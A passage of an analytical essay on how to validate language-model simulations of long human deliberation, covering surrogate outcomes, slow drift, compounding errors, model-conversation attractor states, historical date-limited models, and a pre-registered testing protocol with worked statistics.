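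Nobody can estimate the index for idealized reflection, because there is no dataset of groups that reflected for a thousand years. The assumptions can't be tested on the early data either. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. They could test them in California only by bringing back the data they had set aside. The extrapolation is also much longer for reflection. Nine years is six times as long as six quarters, but the 10,000 years MacAskill imagined are more than a million times as long as a three-day forum.

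Without such data, analysts usually use what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an "autosurrogate". They estimate the long-run effect on a measure from the short-run effect on the same measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Someone who expects a simulator's error after years to equal its error after a weekend is using an autosurrogate with a conversion factor of one. Companies can at least estimate the factor from older experiments.

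One known failure of surrogates applies to simulated deliberators in particular. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an early outcome can fail as a surrogate for a late one even if the treatment's whole effect passes through it, because an unmeasured factor may influence both. In the worst case, the treatment improves the early outcome and worsens the late one. Curiosity might be such a factor in a forum. Curious people may change their minds more over the weekend and keep looking for new arguments afterward, while an agent that copies their weekend shift may lack anything like their curiosity.

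The other failure occurs when a surrogate improves without a matching improvement in the outcome it is meant to predict. Athey and colleagues imagine a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict sales. This works for informative advertisements but not for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Similarly, fine-tuning a simulator to reproduce the shifts in past forums could improve the match without making its agents reason more like people. Using several surrogates reduces this risk, so it is worth comparing who changed their views and how far groups converged, as well as the average shift.

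### A drift too small to detect

Even a simulator that passes a large and careful short-run test could be badly wrong later. Suppose people's average answer to a question is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it would stay at 3 however long they deliberated. The agents also start at 3, but the model's own view is 7, and each round moves them 1% of the remaining distance toward it. After $n$ rounds, their error is

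$$4 \times (1 - 0.99^n)$$

After 3 rounds they have moved 0.12 points. After 300 rounds they have moved 3.8 points, or 95% of the distance.

To detect the error after 3 rounds, researchers would compare changes of opinion among people and agents. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, the number needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 at the usual 5% significance level is

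$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 3^2}{0.12^2} = 9{,}800$$

With 526 people, as in America in One Room, and 526 agents, the smallest difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about half a point.

A better design would reduce the required sample somewhat. Agents cost little to run, so researchers could use a very large number of them and would then need only about 4,900 people. Averaging over many questions would help more, because much of the noise in individual answers cancels out. In America in One Room, changes in people's combined score on 26 proposals had a standard deviation of only about 1.1, which would reduce the requirement to roughly 1,300 per arm. But that works only if the model's bias shifts answers by about the same amount on every question, and adding participants would not remove the uncertainty about what different experts or briefings would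 have done.

The 1% rate is invented, and a short test can often catch the drift that researchers have measured in current simulators. The calculation describes a better simulator, whose builder has removed all the visible drift. The remaining drift would be obvious after 300 rounds, but without people to compare the simulator with, the builder could easily mistake it for the effect of reflection.

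### Errors that compound and errors that fade

In the drift example, each round adds less error than the one before, but errors can also build up faster over time. Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert from records of what the expert did. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that mistakes can compound over many steps because the program's own actions determine the situations it meets next. A driving program that strays toward the edge of the road ends up in situations missing from a good driver's records, so it is more likely to make another mistake. The paper's bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

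For example, suppose a program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making its first mistake at each step, and every step after that mistake is also wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is 0.006 in a 3-step run and about 41 in a 300-step run. That is almost 7,000 times as many in a run 100 times as long.

That is a worst case, since a program may recover. Ross and Bagnell also proposed two algorithms that reduce the problem by training the learner over several episodes of interaction. But these methods need an expert to show what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and no human can show an agent how a person would argue in the 300th round. The DEBATE simulations already fit the theory over three rounds, since errors were larger when agents responded to one another's messages than when they responded to the real ones.

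A short test can miss an error rate that is low per turn but adds up over a long story. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) measured how long language models could continue an interactive story without contradicting it. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, was still consistent after 20 turns in 42% of runs, and 3.5% of runs across all models lasted 100 turns without an explicit conflict. If GPT-5.2 was equally likely to contradict the story on every turn, its error rate was about 4% per turn, and a three-turn test would have found no errors in 88% of runs. Newer models may last longer. But a persona is also a kind of story, and an agent that starts to contradict its own life history no longer represents the person it was based on.

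Reflection might instead correct errors. People who think for longer can notice a false figure or an argument that doesn't follow, and if they keep doing so, early mistakes will matter less and less. Suppose that in each round the agents also move 4% of the distance back toward 3, the answer that people would give, while the model's view still pulls them 1% of the distance toward 7. They then settle where the two pulls balance, at 3.8:

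| Rounds | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 0.80 |

The two simulators are practically identical after 3 rounds, too similar to distinguish using any affordable forum, but after 300 rounds one's error is almost five times as large as the other's.

Correction can also make the long run easier to predict than the short run. If the self-correcting agents had started at 1 instead of 3, they would still be 1.6 points too low after 3 rounds and would fail a short test, but they would end at the same 3.8. Similarly, it is hard to guess how hot a cup of coffee will be in three minutes without knowing how hot it is now, but by tomorrow it will be at room temperature.

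Shao's card puzzle might be a case of this. The agents in reasoning mode solved it far too often to match the short human chats, but their answers could be a better forecast of what people would conclude after a week. However, the agents failed with the renamed cards, which suggests that they could not be relied on to correct themselves. Conflicts of value are harder still, because there may be no correct answer for a group to check itself against.

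The Shin-Kori simulation is a small test of whether errors shrink during a forum. In Jang and colleagues' results, the gap between the simulated and human shares in favor of resuming construction narrowed during the discussion for three models and widened for the other three. GPT-6-luna's error grew from 4 points to 14, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 21 to 10. Three rounds are too few to establish whether models correct themselves, but these results show no general tendency to do so.

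### Where long conversations between models settle

Simulated groups can reach the same conclusion from many starting points without correcting their errors. The drifting agents in the example would converge on the model's view wherever they started. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language. When text passed through ten generations of LLaMA-2, now a very old model, the differences between separate runs fell by about half. The runs approached a common style with regular grammar and fewer kinds of construction. The paper attributes this predictable style to the model's built-in linguistic biases.

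Conversations between chatbots tend to settle too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of one model, the conversations started out alike, but their wording and content then moved toward a pattern typical of that model. Without instructions to take a side, each model's stated opinions also leveled off at its own position. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side of the scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed slightly below the middle.

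One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distances between two sets include the spread within each set, so the measure is always above 1. Two sets that overlap completely and have equal spread would score 2, and half of the eight reported scores are below that. Better evidence is that repeated runs returned to similar regions, and that the models still separated when both speakers had neutral roles.

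Across 17 pairs of different models, the distance between end points was 24% smaller on average than when each model talked to itself. It shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but did not shrink for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drew its partners toward its own style more than they drew it toward theirs, so mixing models does not simply average their views. The long-run result of a mixed panel could therefore depend on which models the builder combines.

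In longer, more open-ended conversations, many models stop discussing anything of substance. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found that most 25-turn conversations ended with the two models repeating each other. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations in which two copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures and systems. When the opening message told them to talk about climbing, they ended up repeating a line about how climbing gyms grade their routes. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less, and the open model OLMo had no single typical ending.

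*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) ran conversations of 60 messages between copies of seven models. Within the first half, four of the models had reached a state known as "spiritual bliss", exchanging meditative and increasingly symbolic messages. Six of the models also took a survey before and after the conversations. Afterward, they were more likely to endorse moral relativism and to say that truth is relative and nature is conscious.

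The shift of several models toward relativism matters for idealized reflection because the nature of morality is among the questions such reflection is supposed to settle. But Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models share training data and methods, so their agreement is not independent evidence that careful thought leads there. The survey about morality also followed only one conversation per model, and the open-ended instructions may explain part of the shift.

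Unlike a simulated forum, these conversations used no personas based on real people, and the most open ones gave the models no question to answer. Structure may prevent some of the strange endings. In the post about attractor states, forbidding GPT-5.2 to design systems did not stop it, but combining the ban with a specific topic kept the conversation on climbing. A panel with a clear question and a moderator would probably stay on its subject for longer. It might still settle on the model's opinion, as the stances in Ko and Geiping's study did, and that would be harder to notice than a conversation that ends in a loop.

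### Arguments and people that the test did not include

A weekend forum can test only how people respond to the arguments raised that weekend. If a simulator perfectly reproduced a 1950 forum on coal power, we could still infer very little about how the same people would have responded to evidence of climate change, which the briefing would not have mentioned. Long reflection is valuable largely because it might turn up such considerations, so the forum leaves the most important part of the process untested.

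People who spend years on a question also change. They acquire new concepts and loyalties, and over 10,000 years descendants with a different upbringing would replace them. An agent whose persona comes from a two-hour interview still has the same persona in round 5,000. If the builder updates the persona, the model has to supply the changes, and nobody can check them against the person interviewed.

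If a simulator responded as people do to arguments unlike any it was tuned on, that would give some support to the premise that the test leaves out nothing important. Researchers could look for such evidence using the partial substitutes they have for a long-run benchmark. A single clear failure on unfamiliar material, like the one with Shao's renamed cards, weakens the premise more than many successes on familiar material strengthen it.

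### Why failure tells us more than success

A simulator's long-run result is hard to trust without a short-run match, but a match is far from enough. Suppose that 10% of simulators would be right about the long run, and that 90% of those would match a weekend forum. Suppose also that half of the simulators that would be wrong about the long run would match the forum, because they drift slowly, have memorized its result or happen to be biased toward it. A match then raises the chance that a simulator is right about the long run from 10% to only 17%, while a mismatch lowers it to 2%.

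Passing a harder test would be more informative. If only one in ten bad simulators could pass, a match would raise the chance that a simulator is good to 50%. Researchers can make tests harder by using polls with large shifts in opposite directions, or topics that were not in the training data. But a drift of 1% per round would go undetected in any weekend test of realistic size, which limits what a short-run success can show.

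The asymmetry depends on good simulators usually passing the short test, but a simulator of idealized reflection may fail it by design, because its builder has removed faults such as fatigue and unequal knowledge. If half of the good simulators and half of the bad ones would match the forum, neither a match nor a mismatch changes the 10%. A builder who relies on this exception should say before the test which faults the simulation leaves out, and the panel should still match the forum when it runs under the forum's own conditions.

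## What can be tested when no group can reflect for long enough?

No human group can deliberate for five hundred rounds to check what a simulated panel concludes, so evidence about those rounds has to be indirect. Researchers can compare simulators with longer human forums or with past moral change, look for agreement between runs, have people inspect parts of a transcript, or ask people whether they accept the conclusion. All five tests are better for ruling out bad simulators than for confirming good ones.

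### Longer human forums

Researchers could tune a simulator on discussions lasting about an hour, stop adjusting it, and use it to predict a weekend forum. If it succeeded, they could test it on an assembly that meets over several months, and then on a survey of its members a year later. The most important measurement is how quickly the error grows as the predicted period gets longer.

Longer forums make slow drift much easier to detect. In the earlier example, agents moved 1% of the way toward the model's own view each round, and detecting the error after 3 rounds required 9,800 people and as many agents. After 30 rounds the error is 1.04 points, and detecting it requires about 130 of each by the same formula. A simulator that partly corrected itself would be 0.63 points off by then, and detecting that would require about 360 of each.

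The builder must not adjust the simulator between forums. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how some hydrologists tune a groundwater model on half of their data and then "verify" it on the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so they tune it again, and the supposed test becomes part of the tuning. A simulator that its builder corrected after every forum could likewise fit every forum's results without having predicted any of them.

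Suitable data are scarce for the longer horizons. The follow-up to America in One Room is unsuitable because its participants had stopped deliberating. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met over about nine months in 2019 and 2020, but an assembly drafts recommendations while it meets, so the proposals its members consider keep changing.

Permanent councils last longest. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has a Citizens' Council of 24 people who each serve for 18 months. According to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), the Council sets the agenda for temporary citizens' panels. Its members therefore don't spend 18 months on one question, and their opinions would make a poor benchmark for long reflection. The Council might still show how people change when they take part for longer. *The Ostbelgien Model*, a review of the first five years,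 finds that people unused to politics often need to take part more than once before they try to take ownership of the process.

The most detailed record of opinions changing within an assembly comes from a small group of 19 MIT students, who met for three days to recommend campus sustainability policies, with a six-day gap before the last day. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recorded the students and used a language model to pick out what each had said about a given proposal at each stage, as described in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*.

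On the second day, the students approved a draft calling on MIT to sell its endowment's fossil fuel investments. After they questioned experts again on the third day, seven withdrew their support and the proposal fell below the required 80%. If all 19 students voted both times and nobody switched to supporting it, support fell from at least 16 votes to at most 12.

Researchers could test whether a simulator tuned on the first two days predicts that reversal, but a failure would be hard to interpret. The students had since added a five-year deadline to the proposal, and three of the seven attributed their switch to voting strategy instead of a change of opinion. Poole-Dayan and colleagues trace another student's switch to an expert who pointed out how little of the endowment was in fossil fuels. But that student had already mentioned the small share on the second day and had supported selling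 anyway to raise awareness. The expert seems to have changed how much the fact mattered to the student, which is the kind of change a simulator of reflection needs to get right. The full transcripts are private, so outside researchers can't run the test.

Even a complete series of forums, lasting from half an hour to nine months, would fall far short of the 10,000 years that MacAskill imagined. Nine months is about 13,000 times as long as half an hour, and 10,000 years is about 13,000 times as long as nine months. If a simulator's error grew slowly over the first range, it might also grow slowly over the second, but no forum could confirm that.

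### Predicting moral change from old texts

History allows comparisons over much longer periods. Researchers could train a model only on text written before a certain date, use it to simulate people of that time reflecting on a moral question, and compare the result with what later generations believed. For example, a 1936 Gallup poll asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. A simulated panel from 1930 could consider the same question for a thousand rounds.

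The model must have no information about what happened next. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to act as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove its information about later events.

Knowledge of later events is a serious problem for *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most ambitious attempt to build models of past centuries. It collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century and built two models for each century. But it made each one by further training Llama 3, a modern model, so even the 13th-century versions started from a model that had been trained on texts about the abolition of slavery.

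One of Qiu and colleagues' benchmarks gives an algorithm the preferences of successive centuries and scores how closely its values match those of later centuries. Some algorithms adopted the current century's preferences, while others extended past trends. Extending trends did better with one standard training method (a best score of 29.5, against 23.3) and slightly worse with another (31.3, against 31.7). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The benchmark uses the project's own models to represent the later centuries, and they acknowledge that these models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. So the benchmark can't yet show whether an algorithm predicts real moral change.

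Other researchers have trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie on English text from before 1931, and in *Introducing talkie* they describe it as the largest such model they knew of. Some later documents got past their filters, and Talkie can give a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. They also used modern models, versions of Claude, to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it during chat training. They say this inevitably makes its behavior less true to the period.

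Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured leakage by asking Talkie, their own TypewriterLM and other such models about 1,744 historical events. On a lenient standard, answers from the chat version of Talkie showed knowledge of about 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and the rate was no higher than 0.6% for any version of TypewriterLM. These rates are low partly because the models have little knowledge of history of any kind. For events before the cutoff, the rate on the same standard was 53% for Talkie and at most about 20% for TypewriterLM.

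Even when leakage is low on average, a single leak can ruin a particular test. One of the later events that leaked into TypewriterLM was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which would compromise a test of whether a panel from 1913 would come to oppose racial segregation. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a publication that started before 1913 and continued for decades. The catalog had listed every volume under the starting year. They add that leaked social values would be much harder to find than leaked facts, and a moral test depends on values.

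Today's date-limited models may also be too weak for the task. TypewriterLM scored 28% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Yakura and colleagues gave participants a structured task with Talkie partly because the model has trouble staying coherent in long conversations. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is still very weak by the standards of late 2026.

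Later cutoffs would help with the shortage of text. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models, each only on text from before a given date, and they describe the accuracy of the models' forecasts as a conservative lower bound. With a cutoff around 2000, researchers could also check the panel's starting opinions against surveys from the time. American support for same-sex marriage, for instance, has roughly doubled since 1999. The drawback is that only about 25 years have passed since that cutoff.

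For earlier periods, nobody knows how well a simulated panel's starting opinions match those of people at the time. The Gallup questions Yakura and colleagues used date from 1936 or later, several years after Talkie's cutoff. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* points out that the surviving texts come mostly from elites. If a panel based on such texts reached the wrong conclusion, the reason might be that it started with the wrong opinions.

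There are also few independent cases, because changes such as the abolition of slavery, votes for women and concern for animals share arguments and sometimes campaigners. A simulator that guessed would correctly predict ten independent moral changes about one time in a thousand. If the ten amount to only three independent changes, it would get them all right one time in eight. A simple rule, such as "people will extend moral concern to more groups", might also predict most of them. In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern*, Leach (2023) looked for this trend in historical texts by measuring how closely words for moral concern were associated with words for people, animals and the environment.

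The most serious difficulty is that moral beliefs change through wars, new technology and the interests of powerful people as well as through arguments, so historical change is not the same as idealized reflection. Many American states passed laws in the early 20th century that allowed forced sterilization of people considered unfit. A panel from 1913 that reflected well might have rejected those laws, and a test against the next 20 years of history would have counted that as a mistake. Comparing the panel with present-day values avoids this error but assumes that present-day values are right.

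### Agreement between runs

If a simulation tracks what people would conclude, its result shouldn't depend much on arbitrary choices. Researchers can test this by rerunning the simulation with a different model, changing the order in which agents speak or read the arguments, and starting the agents with different opinions.

When the results differ, at least some of them depend on the setup, and the builder should report them all. The difference doesn't show which result is wrong, because human reflection might also depend on the order of arguments.

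Agreement is harder to interpret because the models may share the same errors. In the Shin-Kori simulation, six models from four companies all produced a majority for halting construction, and all six were wrong. A standard formula estimates how many independent models a set of $n$ models is worth if their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

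Six models with a correlation of 0.8 between them are equivalent to only 1.2 independent models. Adding another hundred similar models would raise that number to only about 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for simulated deliberation, but it could well be high, since most models learn from much of the same text.

The philosopher Lloyd argues in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* that agreement among climate models counts as evidence when the models have already made successful predictions and the parts that vary between them have independent support. Simulated deliberators don't yet meet either condition. They have mostly failed to predict what happens in real forums, and the sealed monologues suggest that agents often change their minds for reasons unrelated to discussion.

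Agreement between models would be more informative if they were trained on different text. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related through their training on the web, whereas Talkie learned from old books and newspapers. If a much stronger model of that kind reached the same conclusion as a modern one, shared training data would be a less likely explanation. Talkie would be a flawed choice because Claude, a modern model, helped to train it.

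### Checking random steps

People can't read a discussion that runs to millions of words, but they can judge a random sample of its steps. For each step, a reviewer could check whether the agent stated the facts correctly, answered the previous argument and stayed true to its persona.

Suppose reviewers check 300 random steps and find no faults. If the true fault rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 0.05 when $p$ is about 1%, the highest rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would have ten faults on average, and the chance of having none would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

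The table shows how much checking it would take to do better:

| Steps checked, all without a fault | Highest fault rate not ruled out (%) | Chance of at least one fault in 1,000 steps at that rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 | over 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 26 |
| 58,000 | 0.005 | 5 |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. But the figures assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, the fault rate could be as high as about 2% even after they find no faults in 300 steps. Reviewers might be even less reliable in later rounds, when understanding a single step could require following hundreds of earlier ones.

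Not every fault matters, since a later agent may correct or ignore it, but one false premise could decide the outcome. If a 1,000-step transcript contains a single decisive fault, a random check of 300 steps will miss it 70% of the time. Reviewers could be more likely to find it if they also read the steps just before agents changed position. They could locate those steps with a method like the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues used to trace students' votes.

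Spot checks can miss drift completely. In the earlier example, the agents moved at most 0.04 points per round on a scale from 0 to 10, and no reviewer would call that a fault. Spot checks also cannot reveal what an assembly has left out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found 13 workable ideas that the MIT students had mentioned but that appeared in no recommendation, and could not establish why. A reviewer reading random turns would probably have missed these omissions, because no single turn shows that an idea will be absent from the final list.

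### Asking people whether they accept the conclusion

In an endorsement test, people hear the agents' reasons and say whether they accept the conclusion. This leaves the final judgment to actual people, and it would be a warning sign if the people an agent is supposed to represent flatly rejected the conclusion. But the test isn't decisive for conclusions that take years of thought to reach.

Acceptance may show only that the reasons were persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A human expert arguing the other side might therefore not be persuasive enough to counterbalance an AI.

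A fairer test would have the same model argue for the opposite conclusion to a separate random group. Suppose 70% of 400 residents of the coastal town accept the case for paying households to move, and 65% of another 400 accept an equally careful case for building the wall. Most of the apparent endorsement would then come from the quality of the argument. The five-point difference could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 6.5 points.

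Even a short session with a model can change what people believe. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people chat with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess how the model would judge various situations. Before and after the session, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 with Talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 with GPT-5.5. Yet Yakura and colleagues say that Talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed.

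The reasons people hear may also have had little effect on the outcome. If a simulated panel drifted to the model's own view, the model could still write a convincing justification afterward. People who accepted it would be endorsing the argument, which might be sound, but their acceptance wouldn't be evidence that the simulation works.

### How climate scientists handle a similar problem

Climate models also have to predict conditions that nobody has observed directly. *Escape from Model-Land* (quoted in Curry 2019) separates "weather-like" tasks, where researchers can more or less measure whether a model is good enough, from "climate-like" tasks, where they can't fully evaluate the forecasts. Predicting next month's deliberative poll is a weather-like task, while predicting idealized reflection is an extreme climate-like one.

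Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning influences missing from the model can always affect the outcome, and two errors in a model may cancel out and make it look correct. They also warn that input errors too small to affect the fit to past data can cause large deviations over much longer periods. A match with observations can still *confirm* a model, in the sense of making it more likely to be right, and many varied matches confirm it more.

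That standard is too strict to be much use by itself, because it rules out verifying a model of a weekend forum just as much as a model of a thousand-year reflection. Parker (2009) takes a more practical view in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, arguing that a good fit with data might confirm that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, but not the model itself. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but kept using them for some other variables. Similarly, a simulator could be good enough to help a moderator practice but useless for predicting what people would value after a century of thought.

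Climate scientists can justify extrapolating beyond observed conditions in ways that people simulating reflection can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* explains that climate models are built partly on well-tested physics and chemistry. For example, the difference between the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere must equal the change in the energy it stores, however much carbon dioxide it contains. Nobody knows of a comparable law about how arguments change minds.

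They can also test their models on past climates. Tierney, Poulsen and Montañez (2020), in *Past climates inform our future*, call these the only opportunity to observe how the Earth responds to high levels of carbon dioxide. *Paleoclimate data provide constraints on climate models' large-scale response* compares models with evidence from three past periods. The average of the latest models came very close to the global temperatures of those periods. But some models, particularly those that warm very strongly or very weakly in response to carbon dioxide, gave temperatures outside the range the evidence allows.

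No past society has come close to idealized reflection, so no record could rule out a simulator in the same way. The closest substitutes for physical laws are regularities in how real groups deliberate, such as how little members' opinions converge. Researchers have observed this limited convergence over minutes and days, but it might not hold for a group that kept talking for ten years.

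## What would a credible validation regime require?

There is no established law of how arguments change minds, so trust in a simulator has to rest mainly on a record of correct predictions. Existing comparisons don't provide that record, because researchers mostly used forums whose results were already public. A credible regime would collect predictions before forums take place and compare their accuracy with that of simpler methods.

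### A protocol in eight steps

1. State the claim. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, argue for "operational validity", which means that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They reviewed 35 papers in which language-model agents stood in for interacting people. Simulations meant to test the design of a social media site, for instance, tended to check whether the agents' posts were worded like real ones, which has little to do with how users react to one another. The builder of a simulated forum should therefore name the population, the kind of topic, the result to be predicted and the largest acceptable error before running anything.

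2. Choose forums whose results appeared after the model's training ended. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, make the absence of "training leakage" a condition for valid prediction. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found a likely case of leakage. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on the widely cited General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programs. A fixed rule, such as including every deliberative poll that one organizer holds in a given year, would also stop builders from picking easy topics.

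3. Seal and register the predictions. The builder should deposit them with somebody else, along with the model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the scoring rule. Otherwise a builder could run the simulation many times and report the best result. The version matters because updates change a model's answers. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, asked three versions of GPT-3.5, a very old model, to rate how harmful various claims were. The average rating changed even for a set of harmless claims like "A circle is round."

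4. Match the information, time and survey wording. Agents should get the same briefing and answer the same questions with the same options, including "undecided". Hours are hard to match, since a model can read a 70-page sourcebook in seconds, so it makes more sense to match the number of sessions and turns. What the experts say is a problem for sealed predictions, because nobody knows it in advance. The builder could seal one prediction before the forum and another after giving the agents a transcript of the expert sessions, but before anyone sees the final survey.

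5. Record individual paths as well as averages. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give an example of what an average error can hide. Two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A simulator that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is one that predicts 3 and 5, but only the second can tell the two people apart.

6. Run controls on the mechanism, such as hiding the other agents' messages, if the claim goes beyond a pure forecast.

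7. Use several simulators and many topics, including moral ones. Peng and colleagues found that simulated answers matched people less well on politics and on questions where one answer makes a person look good. Moral questions often have both features. The purpose of using several simulators is to learn whether a method works on more than one model. Their agreement is weak evidence, because when the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

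8. Have outsiders score the result, and let them hold the human data until the predictions are in. In 15 of the 35 papers that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, the only validation was subjective, such as a judgment that the agents' behavior looked believable.

### Baselines to beat

A simulator deserves credit only for what it adds to cheaper methods.

| Baseline | How it predicts the result | What beating it would show |
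|---|---|---|
| No change | Repeats the first survey | The simulator captures some effect of the forum |
| Simple averaging | Moves each person part of the way toward the people they talk to | The simulated discussion adds something to a formula |
| Regression on demographics | Uses past forums to predict changes from age, party and so on | The simulator has learned more than group tendencies |
| Human forecasters | People read the briefing and guess | The simulator beats informed judgment |
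| Direct question | The same model estimates the final percentages without any agents | Simulating the forum was worth the trouble |

Simple averaging is a baseline for convergence and individual paths, but not for the average shift, because when two people move equally far toward each other, their average does not change.

Asking a model directly for the response percentages may be the hardest baseline to beat. Bang and colleagues found that simulating 16 separate personas did not consistently do better. They tested ordinary polls with no discussion, so the result might differ for deliberative forums, but a builder who skips this comparison can't know whether the agents are needed.

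Researchers rarely ask people to make the same forecasts as the models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with human research subjects. Only one of those studies compared the models' predictions on new scenarios with people's predictions.

### Setting a pass mark

Researchers often treat a simulation as a match if its result is not significantly different from the human one. This makes small, noisy forums the easiest to match. An equivalence test instead requires the builder to choose a margin in advance and show that the true gap is smaller.

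Suppose that 59% of 500 participants support a proposal after deliberating, and the margin is 5 points. The standard error of the human result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. At the usual 5% level, the simulation passes if

$$|\text{gap}| + 1.645 \times 2.2 < 5$$

so the observed gap has to be under about 1.4 points. (The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for a prediction that is too high and one for a prediction that is too low.) This ignores random variation in the simulation, which would make the limit stricter.

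The test is very hard to pass with a single forum. Even a simulator that predicted the public's true considered opinion exactly would pass only 47% of the time, because the forum's result would often miss that opinion by more than 1.4 points. The forum would need about 830 participants to give that simulator an 80% chance of passing. If group members' influence on one another raises the standard error by a quarter, as in the earlier example, the limit falls below half a point.

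Equivalence claims need checking. In one example, *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) compares 100 human answers per condition with 123 simulated ones and reports that they are equivalent within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.01). With the variance assumed in the example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.028, larger than the margin. Even identical averages would give a p-value of about 0.24, so the data could not have shown equivalence.

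The acceptable margin of error depends on how the simulation will be used. An error of five percentage points may not matter to someone planning a public meeting, but it would make a forecast useless if the forum is likely to split 51 to 49.

### Why topics matter more than agents

Adding agents does little to improve a test, because agents running on one model share its errors about the topic. Suppose those errors vary between topics with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 500 agents, random differences between runs add about 2.2 points of noise, so the typical error is

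$$\sqrt{8^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 8.3$$

With 50,000 agents it is still 8.0.

The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of independent topics. Hullman and colleagues make a similar point about psychology experiments, where the scenarios are a sample from a larger population just as the participants are. With gaps $d_t$ on $T$ topics, researchers can estimate the simulator's typical error after removing the sampling noise in the human results:

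$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^2 - SE^2}$$

If the average squared gap is 30 and the standard error is 2.2 points, the typical error is about 5 points.

That estimate is rough when there are few topics. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the true typical gap (before subtracting the noise) could be 36% larger than the measured one with 20 topics, and more than twice as large with five. Adding questions from the same forum helps less than adding forums, because those questions share the same briefing, experts and participants.

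Finding rare but serious failures also requires testing many topics. On the older surveys that Bang and colleagues used, the worst-predicted tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A simulator with no serious miss in 20 forums could still miss badly in as many as 14% of all forums, because a simulator with that failure rate would have no serious miss in 20 forums about one time in 20.

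Some of the topics should be ones on which people's opinions barely changed, because a test made up entirely of large shifts would not reveal whether models produce shifts that did not occur in people. Hullman and colleagues describe a test of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

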